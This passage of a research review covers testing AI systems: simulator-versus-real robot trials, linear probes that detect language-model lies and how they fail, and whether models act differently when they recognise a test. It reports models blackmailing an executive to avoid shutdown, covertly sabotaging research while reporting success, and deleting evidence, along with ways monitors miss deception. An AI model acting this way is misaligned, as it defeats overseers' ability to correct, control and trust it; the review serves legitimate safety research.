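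The method also produces a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials. It requires only that scores have known limits, such as 0 and 1, not that they follow a particular distribution. If developers used the method repeatedly to calculate 90% intervals, at least 90% of the intervals would contain the true average. This holds even if the simulator is poor, though the intervals will then be wide.

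Whether the simulated trials help depends on how much the differences within pairs vary:

*variance of (real − simulated) = variance of real + variance of simulated − 2 × r × standard deviation of real × standard deviation of simulated*

Here *r* is the correlation between one policy's real and simulated scores across situations, which can be low even if the simulator ranks policies well. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the differences between them vary less than the real scores only when *r* is above 0.5. When *r* is below 0.5, the developer would do better to ignore the simulator.

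Badithela and colleagues compared simulated and real scores for a robot policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested on other objects. They used 60 objects both in simulation and in the real world, and up to 700 more in simulation only. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and combining the two kinds of trials matched the precision of real trials alone with over 25% fewer real trials. For the π0 policy, tested with four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction in real trials was just over 20%.

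Without the hardest of the four positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulation results apparently reflected that one position was harder than the others, but little else about where π0 would fail. Running more simulations wouldn't have solved this. Even with all four positions, the benefit levelled off within about 5,000 extra simulated trials, because the correction still depended on 60 real ones.

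The guarantee also requires the simulated and real situations to come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues could meet this condition only approximately, because most of their extra objects came from online collections and had no real counterpart in the laboratory.

### Rare and dangerous failures

All these comparisons concern ordinary tasks and mostly ordinary failures, such as missing a cup or leaving a drawer open. Their results would be almost the same even if the simulator got every dangerous failure wrong. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of runs and crushes a glass in one run in 2,000. If the simulator leaves out the crushed glass, the policy's success rate changes by at most 0.05 percentage points, which has almost no effect on a correlation across policies whose success rates range from 0% to 100%.

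The real tests are also too small to reliably show such failures. Ranawaka and colleagues ran each policy 25 times per task, so a dangerous act that occurs in 1% of runs would probably not appear. Even if it did, their main score might not reflect it, because it measures only whether the robot completed the steps of the task, and a robot that knocked over a glass on its way to the drawer could still get full marks.

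Simulators may reproduce dangerous failures less accurately than ordinary ones. Physical harm usually involves contact, and Jain and colleagues say that soft objects and complex contact remain difficult for current simulators. The error that misled Kadian and colleagues was in how Habitat simulated a robot hitting a wall. Learned simulators are also limited to what their training videos contain. Wang and colleagues took the starting positions for their comparison from the same range as the simulator's training data, so their result provides little evidence about unusual scenes.

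*A Practical Recipe* comes closer to testing failure prediction, because it examines which changes to a task make policies fail. It varied the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects. In the real world, unfamiliar objects hurt performance the most, followed by changes of layout. The simulator REALM reproduced that order. Another simulator, VLA-Arena, made layout the biggest problem and unfamiliar objects a much smaller one, so a developer who relied on it would have worked on the wrong weakness. However, these are still ordinary failures, and there were only five real runs for each combination of policy, task and type of change.

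Traffic simulations can be checked more directly, because police record real crashes. The crash rate at the simulated roundabout in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* nearly matched the real one, but that result is for traffic as a whole and doesn't show that a simulator can predict the crashes of a particular self-driving system. Developers who use importance sampling to estimate a car's crash rate still depend on the simulator to reproduce each dangerous encounter accurately.

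Testing household robots on real hazards is dangerous, which makes simulation attractive but also hard to check, because confirming the results from the Gemini Robotics Team's generated hazards would require some real trials. Developers could at least start with harmless stand-ins, such as plastic cups, and compare how often a robot crushes or drops them in simulation and in reality.

Badithela and colleagues' correction can't fill this gap with a small number of real trials. If neither the 60 real runs nor the matching simulated runs include a dangerous failure, the correction is zero. By the rule of three, the 60 pairs are still compatible with a real failure in up to 5% of the runs that look safe in simulation.

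## Do lie detectors for AI models trained on staged lies recognise unprompted ones?

The closest AI counterpart of a fall detector is a probe that monitors a language model for lies. Models seldom lie unprompted, so researchers usually train these probes on models they have told to lie, or on statements written for the purpose. The probes recognise some unprompted lies but miss many others, and they often react to something that merely accompanied lying in the training data. Much larger training sets gave better results in 2026, but nearly all the lies in the tests were staged too. The gap between staged and natural lies is therefore less well measured than the gap between staged and real falls.

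### How researchers train a probe

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

*score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b*

The *h* values are the activations at one layer, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. A higher score means the activations look more like those of a lie.

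Most later work starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train it, and Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe how to set its threshold:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Insert it as the model's answer twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
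3. Record the activations at every token of the answer except the last five. The probe then sees "The blue whale is the" but not the ending that makes the statement true or false.
4. Do this for about 200 statements, and use logistic regression to find the weights that best separate the honest versions from the deceptive ones.
5. To score a new answer, average the probe's scores over its tokens.
6. Score the model's answers to ordinary requests, and set the threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it. With 1,000 ordinary answers, about ten would set off the alarm.

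The model tells no lies in this training data. The statements are off-policy, meaning that the model didn't write them (text it writes itself is on-policy). Since the two versions differ only in the instruction, the probe learns what an instruction to deceive does to the activations.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1 and guesswork gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the probe scores honest answers higher than lies more often than not. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, depends on the score threshold for calling an answer a lie, while AUROC does not.

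### From the first probe to harder tests

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on more elaborate lies than it had trained on. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one scenario, in which the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. The invented situation gives the model a reason to lie, but nobody instructs it to. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.96 on tests such as this one.

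The probe also reportedly caught 96% of the lies in a role-playing test while flagging 1% of ordinary answers. When Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce that result, they found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of each answer's average score. With the calculation corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies. The original threshold was therefore too low and would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

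*Liars' Bench*, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, was a harder test. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open models and divided into seven datasets. On most of the datasets, probes trained on instruction pairs had a balanced accuracy near chance at the 1% threshold. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. The standard probe's AUROC on that dataset was 0.12, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

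Al Zami and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe at a different layer. It generally scored these denials higher than honest answers, but still flagged none of them at the 1% threshold. This can happen because the threshold is chosen on ordinary requests, and in a different setting the scores for both lies and honest answers can all fall below it. The fall detector whose threshold was set on crash mats had a similar problem with soft falls.

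Training on off-policy text, which the model did not generate, may be part of the problem. Al Zami and colleagues cite a finding by Kirch and colleagues (2026) that probes perform worse when trained on such text. The wording of the training instruction also matters. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on a small open model, Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the facts only 2.5%.

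They also tested the standard probe on ten sets of on-policy lies, where its AUROC averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was explicitly told to lie, but only 0.374 on a set in which pressure, such as being assigned the role of company spokesperson, leads the model to contradict facts it has learned. The best single replacement probe, chosen on held-out examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each set raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. On lies they generated to specification, the probe trained for the matching type of deception beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

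Probes trained on part of each test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the lies from the honest answers in those nine sets, although some of that information may be specific to each set.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) is the closest equivalent to training a fall detector on staged falls and testing it on real ones. Every scenario gave Llama-3.1-70B a fact and a question about it. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the "spontaneous" version, the prompt only gave the model an incentive to deceive.

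| Training lies | Test lies | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |

The probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.107 lower on spontaneous lies than on instructed ones. About 0.066 of that drop arises because spontaneous lies are harder to detect, since even a probe trained on them scored only 0.934. The other 0.041 comes from training on instructed lies instead of spontaneous ones. That is much smaller than the 0.33 drop in F1 that Mantis showed from training on staged falls, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

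The 0.893 figure also slightly overstates how well training on instructed lies works, because it comes from the best of several ways of reading the activations. When Luikham also trained probes to classify the type of deception, those trained on instructed lies correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

Instructed and spontaneous lies seem to differ in timing. A probe trained and tested on the spontaneous scenarios scored 0.530, barely above chance, just before the model began its answer. An instruction to lie is already in the prompt by then, so a probe trained on instructed lies can learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

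### What a probe can learn instead of lying

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts by giving models roles whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from these characters and half from the same models as ordinary assistants. They then applied eight earlier probes, along with an adapted version of one of them.

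On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But a probe could do this by detecting the instruction to play a character. To remove that clue, the researchers put both answers after the same character instruction. The standard probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438. For a probe that reads the model's activations at its reply to "Did you lie?", it fell from 0.901 to 0.328. It hardly changed (0.906 to 0.901) for a probe trained on nearly 130,000 answers that included honest and dishonest responses to the same prompts.

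Lie detectors were particularly prone to treating obedience as a sign of honesty. Developers train models to be honest, so a lie usually breaks a rule. von Klinski and colleagues reversed this relationship by asking for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and supplying either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. The standard probe's AUROC was 0.170, and all but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.5, the level expected by chance. The exception scored 0.956 on this test, but only 0.196 and 0 on two of the other four.

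They also trained a new probe on simple facts, including questions that the prompt orders the model to answer incorrectly. A true answer to those questions is disobedient and unlikely, so the probe can't rely on obedience or likelihood to identify truth. The new probe scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same character instruction. Its perfect score on the brackets test is less impressive, because the researchers designed its training data to remove that clue. Other false clues probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for false clues almost perfectly but still scored 0.171 on the characters.

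Detectors that read only text have similar problems. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, tested one meant to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The detector caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive answers came from a mixture of models, but 2% when they came from the same model, because it had learned to tell models apart.

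Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models to hide something without being instructed to. One model assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine grammar in translations, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. On 13 such models, the standard probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.85 on lies told under instruction. For the "Did you lie?" probe, the figure fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

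Training the models to lie explains only part of this loss. The standard probe also performed at chance when the researchers instructed an unmodified model to keep the gender secret, so it apparently can't recognise this kind of lie however it arises. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused that probe's decline.

### Larger and more varied training sets

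*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that staged lies can train a useful detector. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including ordinary questions, deception games, false reports about the use of software tools and very long conversations. Nearly all the data is off-policy, meaning it was not written by the model being probed. Of the nine main models probed, only two had written any of the data, and neither had written more than 3%.

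Most of the families add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to an existing conversation. The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. This means "Yes" is sometimes true and sometimes false, so a probe can't rely on that word or on the honesty of the first answer. The researchers also balanced the number of lies and honest answers and controlled for conversation length.

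The researchers tested the probes on software agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. Some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task as well as the user's request. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of environments, slightly above the best monitors that read only the agents' visible actions (0.977 and 0.976).

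The probes' advantage was larger at a 1% false alarm rate. On one model, the best probe flagged a share of the steps after the side task began that was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a strong text monitor's. But the researchers set each detector's threshold using the honest steps of the same test. A developer has to set it before seeing how the agent behaves in use, and the probes in *Liars' Bench* failed under that condition.

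The improvement extends to some of the models on which earlier probes had done poorly. Hollinsworth and colleagues reused seven kinds of secret-keeping model from Cooney and colleagues and trained an eighth. Their probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret about gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately fails at mathematics. The two earlier probes had averaged about 0.75. However, a much simpler method did as well as the new probe. It asks the model whether it responded truthfully and measures how strongly it leans towards admitting the falsehood. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

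Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found little benefit from training on varied lies. They collected about 200,000 answers in 12 settings, including flattery, denial of abilities and false explanations of the model's own reasoning. The lies were mostly on-policy. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether their own answers were lies, training on half the types of lie and testing on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets didn't help.

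If off-policy data were the main problem, these detectors should have done better than those of Hollinsworth and colleagues. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. One fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 examples at a time, while the other left the model unchanged and trained separate probes on up to 153,000 examples. The probes were still improving at that size, but each smaller sample drew equally from all 28 families, so the improvement came from more examples rather than more kinds of lie.

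A plausible explanation is that variety helps when it separates lying from the clues that usually accompany it. The four combinations of answer and follow-up are designed to do this, as are the disobedient true answers of von Klinski and colleagues. A new setting whose lies have their own recognisable wording only gives the detector another wording to learn. Similarly, varied scenes helped a camera detect falls, while 35 types of staged fall did little for a motion sensor.

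Even a very high AUROC may not be enough for routine monitoring. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of Google's Gemini working as an agent under pressure. The AUROC for outright false statements was 0.979, but the probe caught only 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that allowed 1%. If lies are rare, most alarms at either threshold would be false.

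The activations in that test came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed Gemini's transcripts. The probe must therefore have detected something in the transcripts rather than Gemini's intentions. GLM's activations might reflect, for example, a contradiction between a report and an earlier result.

### Deciding whether a model lied

A lie is harder to confirm than a fall, which video, a witness or the person who fell can verify. A lie requires a false statement and a belief that it is false, and researchers can only infer the belief.

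Smith and colleagues describe a widely used honesty test in which the model plays an agent guarding secret documents and has to tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of its character's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked who had probably written prompts like this one, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. A novelist isn't lying when a character lies, so a lie detector that doesn't flag Gemini's response may be right, even though the test counts that as a miss.

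A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, although it readily abandoned its role in the honesty test. In another case, a user said that a correct answer about viruses would help build a bioweapon and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 chose a wrong letter and then wrote that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which is closer to an awkward refusal than to a lie. Other false answers may be reflexes, as when researchers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice.

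These difficulties affect a large share of the labels. About 25% of Hopkins and colleagues' labels changed after a stronger model reviewed them. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the answer key for part of *Liars' Bench*, and the check contradicted the key on 34% of the samples marked as lies. If the key is wrong, some of those "lies" were correct answers. Such errors can lower a good detector's score, but they can also give a detector credit for recognising role-play.

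Researchers can label lies with more certainty by defining them more narrowly. Hollinsworth and colleagues mainly trained on statements that contradict a fact given earlier in the conversation, and estimated that only 0.74% of their labels were wrong. This definition leaves out statements that are true but misleading. Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies for which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They acknowledge that this is circular, because establishing the belief is itself a form of lie detection. Selecting lies this way also favours a monitor that reads the reasoning, which partly explains why theirs had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the secret-keeping models.

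In most tests of "unprompted" lies, researchers still stage the lies, but with an incentive, a role or special training instead of an order to lie.

| Test | What led to the lies | Basis for calling an answer a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Luikham | An incentive in a scenario written by a model | A judge model compared the answer with the stated fact |
| von Klinski and colleagues | A role with false beliefs | The same model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant |
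| Hopkins and colleagues | Pressure in invented settings | The answer conflicted with the model's answer without pressure |
| Cooney and colleagues, secret-keeping models | Fine-tuning by the researchers | The model's reasoning stated the secret |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, agents | An instruction to pursue a hidden task | A judge model labelled each action |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, political answers | The developers' own training | A judge model rated the answer's truthfulness |

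Of the examples here, the political answers come closest to natural deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues put 90 politically sensitive questions to models developed in China, which often repeat the government's position on such questions. No researcher told the models to lie or gave them a role. On every model except the smallest, all the probes trained on staged falsehoods had an AUROC of at least 0.98.

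The test was easier than real monitoring because it included only answers that the judge rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful. It also covered only one kind of falsehood. The same models sometimes answered these questions truthfully, which suggests that they had the information. But a model that repeats an official position might be lying, giving an automatic learned response, or playing a role with different beliefs, and the judge's rating can't distinguish between these.

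## Do AI models behave in invented scenarios as they would in real use?

AI models often behave differently in invented scenarios than in real use, partly because their behaviour depends on whether they take the scenario to be real. A model may behave better than it would in use if it recognises a test of its conduct, or worse if it thinks nothing in the scene is real. Experiments that suppress a model's awareness of being tested suggest that some tests that found no misbehaviour overstate how well the model would behave in use, although the effect varies widely between scenarios.

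### An assistant that blackmails an executive

The best-known invented scenario comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic. In it, a model handles email for a fictional company. The emails reveal that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. Nobody tells the model to blackmail the executive, but it can send emails, and the scenario leaves it few other ways to avoid being shut down.

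Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested.

That gap may not be an effect of recognising a test, since the researchers didn't assign runs to the groups. If the model happens to start a run cautiously, it may both voice a suspicion that it is being tested and refuse to blackmail, without the suspicion causing the refusal.

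*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) comes closer to a proper experiment. Its researchers ran the blackmail scenario on a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B that they had trained to accept facts stated in its prompt. Without any added fact, the model blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs. When told that the mailbox was a live corporate account, it did so in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where in the prompt the statement appeared. Chance could easily explain differences of that size. The model had voiced suspicion in only 5 of 120 runs without the statement, so there was little suspicion for the statement to reduce. The model's goal had a larger effect. An instruction to put results ahead of ethics raised the blackmail rate, but only when it was in the model's standing instructions.

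### Contrived scenes and existence proofs

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare this kind of research with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Trainers unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see, then reported the most impressive ones. Summerfield and colleagues think researchers who write elaborate scenes may prompt misconduct in much the same way. They note that the creators of the blackmail scenario admitted to putting the model under strong pressure and closing off other ways for it to meet its goal.

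Summerfield and colleagues also criticize the lack of controls. In many of these scenarios, researchers give a model two conflicting aims and treat its wavering as sinister. The paper's suggested control is a harmless equivalent, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, its wavering over a shutdown order is weak evidence of scheming. They also compare the model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to hurt anyone off stage.

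The usual reply is that an invented scenario can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens. For example, Summerfield and colleagues quote the researchers who devised the insider-trading scenario that others have used to test probes. Those researchers declined to estimate how likely the behaviour was in practice and called their result "an existence proof".

The rate of misbehavior in real use is how often a situation arises multiplied by how often the model misbehaves in it. *Agentic Misalignment* measured only the second number, for a handful of situations. Suppose that one session in 10 million gives a model both a threat of shutdown and damaging information about the person responsible. A billion sessions would contain 100 such situations. A blackmail rate of 96% would produce 96 attempts, and a rate of 6.5% would produce six or seven. If the situation were 100 times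 rarer, even the higher rate would produce only about one attempt.

People who give this reply concede most of what the critics say about frequency, but they don't answer the critics' doubts about the second number. If a model blackmails only because the scene reads like a thriller, its rate of blackmail in a real office might be close to zero, and the scenario wouldn't prove that real blackmail can happen.

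A real case, outside any researcher's simulation, is better evidence on that point. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of the matplotlib software library after he rejected its code. The agent was trying to coerce him into reversing the decision, though this was not blackmail.

Most of the researchers' report concerns new simulations. They say they deliberately searched for failures and often tailored the details to the models they were working with. In one simulation, a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states, and its manager has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing the key data with zeros and then reporting success.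 Of the eleven other models tested, one made a single covert change and ten made none in 200 runs.

Gemini was run only 20 times in this scene, so its true rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating the other models' low rates as reassuring, since a slightly different version of the scene might have produced higher ones.

### Two opposite errors

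A model may behave unusually in a test if it recognizes that someone is testing it (evaluation awareness) or believes that the people or systems it acts on are not real (simulation awareness). The two often occur together, but a model could recognize a test run on live systems, and a model in ordinary use could wrongly conclude that its surroundings are fake.

Evaluation awareness would usually lower the measured rate of misconduct, because developers train models to behave well and a model may take more care when it expects a grade. Simulation awareness could raise it, because deleting a file or threatening an executive does no harm if neither exists. The combined effect is easy to write down. Let *s* be the share of runs in which the model thinks the scene is a test, *a* its rate of misconduct in those runs, and *u* its rate in the rest:

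*measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × u*

If the model would also misbehave at rate *u* in the real situation, the error is:

*measured rate − u = s × (a − u)*

In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of runs when it suspected a test and 55.1% when it didn't. If it suspected a test in half of its runs, the measured rate would be 30.8%, which understates the 55.1% rate by about 24 percentage points.

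The sabotage results for Gemini 3.1 Pro point slightly the other way. It suggested that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs, and secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. If those other 8 runs reflect real use, the measured rate of 55% is five points too high. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that 20 runs are too few to establish this, but they find it striking that the model with nearly all the covert sabotage also voiced the most suspicion.

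A model might also misbehave because it infers that researchers want to see misconduct. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models they were serving real users, but the models still classified 15% to 55% of the conversations as tests. Text in the style of an AI researcher, with citations and technical terms, raised that share by 13 to 27 percentage points. Baek and colleagues argue that a scheming model ought to behave well when it classifies a conversation as a test, so misconduct in those conversations looks more like a performance for researchers.

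The argument is weakened by a mismatch in the evidence. The paper measures suspicion using short passages paired with programming questions, but the misconduct it tries to explain occurred in different conversations. It also acknowledges that a scheming model might distrust the clues and misbehave anyway. Still, if the paper's explanation is right, tests overstate the risk, and few studies of misconduct try to rule that explanation out.

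Invented scenarios can overstate one model's misbehaviour and understate another's, which makes trends hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report released with the model, says the model acted deceptively in two of about 52,000 runs of an expanded set of blackmail-style scenarios. Earlier Claude models had regularly crossed ethical lines in the same scenarios. But Sonnet 4.5 was also much more likely to consider that it was being tested, and Anthropic notes that the earlier models may have recognised the fiction and "played along". If they did, and if Sonnet 4.5 behaved better because it suspected a test, the model improved less than the scores suggest.

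More runs would not settle the question, because the 52,000 prompts are variations on a few handmade scenes. For its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic left out the full results from these scenarios because it didn't trust them to represent behaviour in real extreme situations.

Volunteers who stage falls for a fall detector also know they are acting, which changes how they land. But they don't care whether the detector catches the fall, so a researcher can study how staged falls differ from real ones and perhaps correct for the difference. This is probably harder with an AI model, because it may have learned in training which behavior scores well in invented scenarios, and a new version may react differently to the same scenario.

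### How well can models recognise a test?

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests and which from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

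Li and colleagues then repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. They also chose the most revealing questions separately for each model, because a question that works well on one can be nearly useless on another. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

Some of this apparent skill at recognising tests comes from responding to which model wrote the answers. All the models that Li and colleagues compared were more likely to judge a conversation to be real use if a Claude model had written its answers. Which model wrote the answers explained about 11% of the variation in scores on real conversations, when it should have explained none. Lie detectors that learn to tell models apart have the same fault.

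Classifying a finished transcript on request is also easier than noticing a test in the middle of a task. Summerfield and colleagues object to calling transcript classification "awareness", because an image classifier can separate indoor scenes from outdoor ones even though it has no information about whether its own computer is indoors.

Models are less likely to mention that they might be in a test when nobody asks them about it. In the sabotage scenarios that Souly and colleagues ran, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively.

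But a model may recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In each of six open models, the probe separated test questions from ordinary chat with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no suspicion, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would express any. The probe may partly be responding to the style of benchmark questions, which differ from chat in many ways. Even so, counting a model's remarks about being tested probably underestimates how often it recognises a test.

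Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model. The model's output referred so often to being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Models often recognise these tests by the task. When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary programming jobs in their simulated workplace, models could hardly distinguish the transcripts from real ones, and the best was 62% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. The sabotage scenarios remained recognisable in the same workplace. Souly and colleagues argue that this recognition need not spoil a test, because a real request of the same kind would look equally suspicious and the model would react the same way. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the real request has the same suspicious features, and a real opportunity for sabotage might instead come up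 in the middle of weeks of dull work.

People seem to find invented scenarios more convincing than models do. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, most of them on topics such as honesty, manipulation and resistance to oversight. Five people rated each of 100 scenarios from the set, and the paper reports an "overall realism" of 4.10 out of 5.

That figure is the average of five scales, only two of which measure realism. Those two scored lower, at 3.86 for plausibility and 3.91 for naturalness. The other three measure whether the user's intent is clear, whether the issue matters, and whether the scenario tests what it claims to test. Real users can be implausible too, and Petrova and Burden report no ratings of real conversations, so it is hard to know whether 3.9 is good.

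Models judge these scenes more harshly when they can compare them with real transcripts. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, cite an earlier finding that models rated audits made with Petri, the automated auditor, as less realistic than real transcripts in 95% of pairs. In their own tests, Claude Opus 4.8 picked the standard audit as more realistic than the real transcript only 2% of the time. The human raters judged other scenarios and answered an easier question, since a scene can seem plausible to a person who reads it alone and still seem less realistic than a real transcript in nearly every comparison.

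### Changing what a model believes about the scene

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers have to change that recognition and keep everything else the same. Telling the model that it is deployed is a poor way to do this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add a particular marker to its output in what look like tests. The marker almost disappeared when the prompt stated that the scene was not an evaluation, but a statement that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate deployed models.

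Anthropic intervened inside the model instead. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers worked roughly like this:

1. Find directions in the model's activations that seem to represent a test or a fiction. One came from subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".
2. Run the model on a set of scenes that tempt it to misbehave, and push its activations away from one of these directions at every token.
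3. Count how often it misbehaves, and compare that with the untouched model and with a model pushed along random directions.

They tried fourteen directions on 100 scenes built as traps. Untouched, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in over 80% of them and never misbehaved.

| Scenes | Mentions a test, untouched | Misbehaves, untouched | Misbehaves, awareness suppressed | Older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
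| 100 traps | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Ten random directions of matching strength produced no misconduct in the traps, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the increase. In one trap, the model has been leaking company techniques to students, and a maintenance window lets it delete the evidence without leaving a record. The unmodified model refused without mentioning a test. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Unspoken awareness of being tested may therefore have contributed to the original refusal, though Anthropic also considers that suppressing the direction may simply have damaged the model's reasoning.

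The 8–9% figure could overstate or understate the effect. It is the highest result among the fourteen directions, most of which gave 5% or less, and the researchers adjusted the strength of the push to make its effects as visible as possible. Both choices tend to exaggerate the effect. Suppressing a direction could also remove some of the model's sense of right and wrong along with its awareness of tests. On the other hand, the push may have left some awareness intact, which would make the effect look too small.

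The effect of suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested varied between scenarios. In the traps, its rate rose most of the way back to its predecessor's, so recognising the test could account for much of its apparent improvement there. In the research scenes, its rate rose to only a few per cent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4, so most of the improvement remained. In the scenes about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5 seldom mentioned a test, and suppression made no difference.

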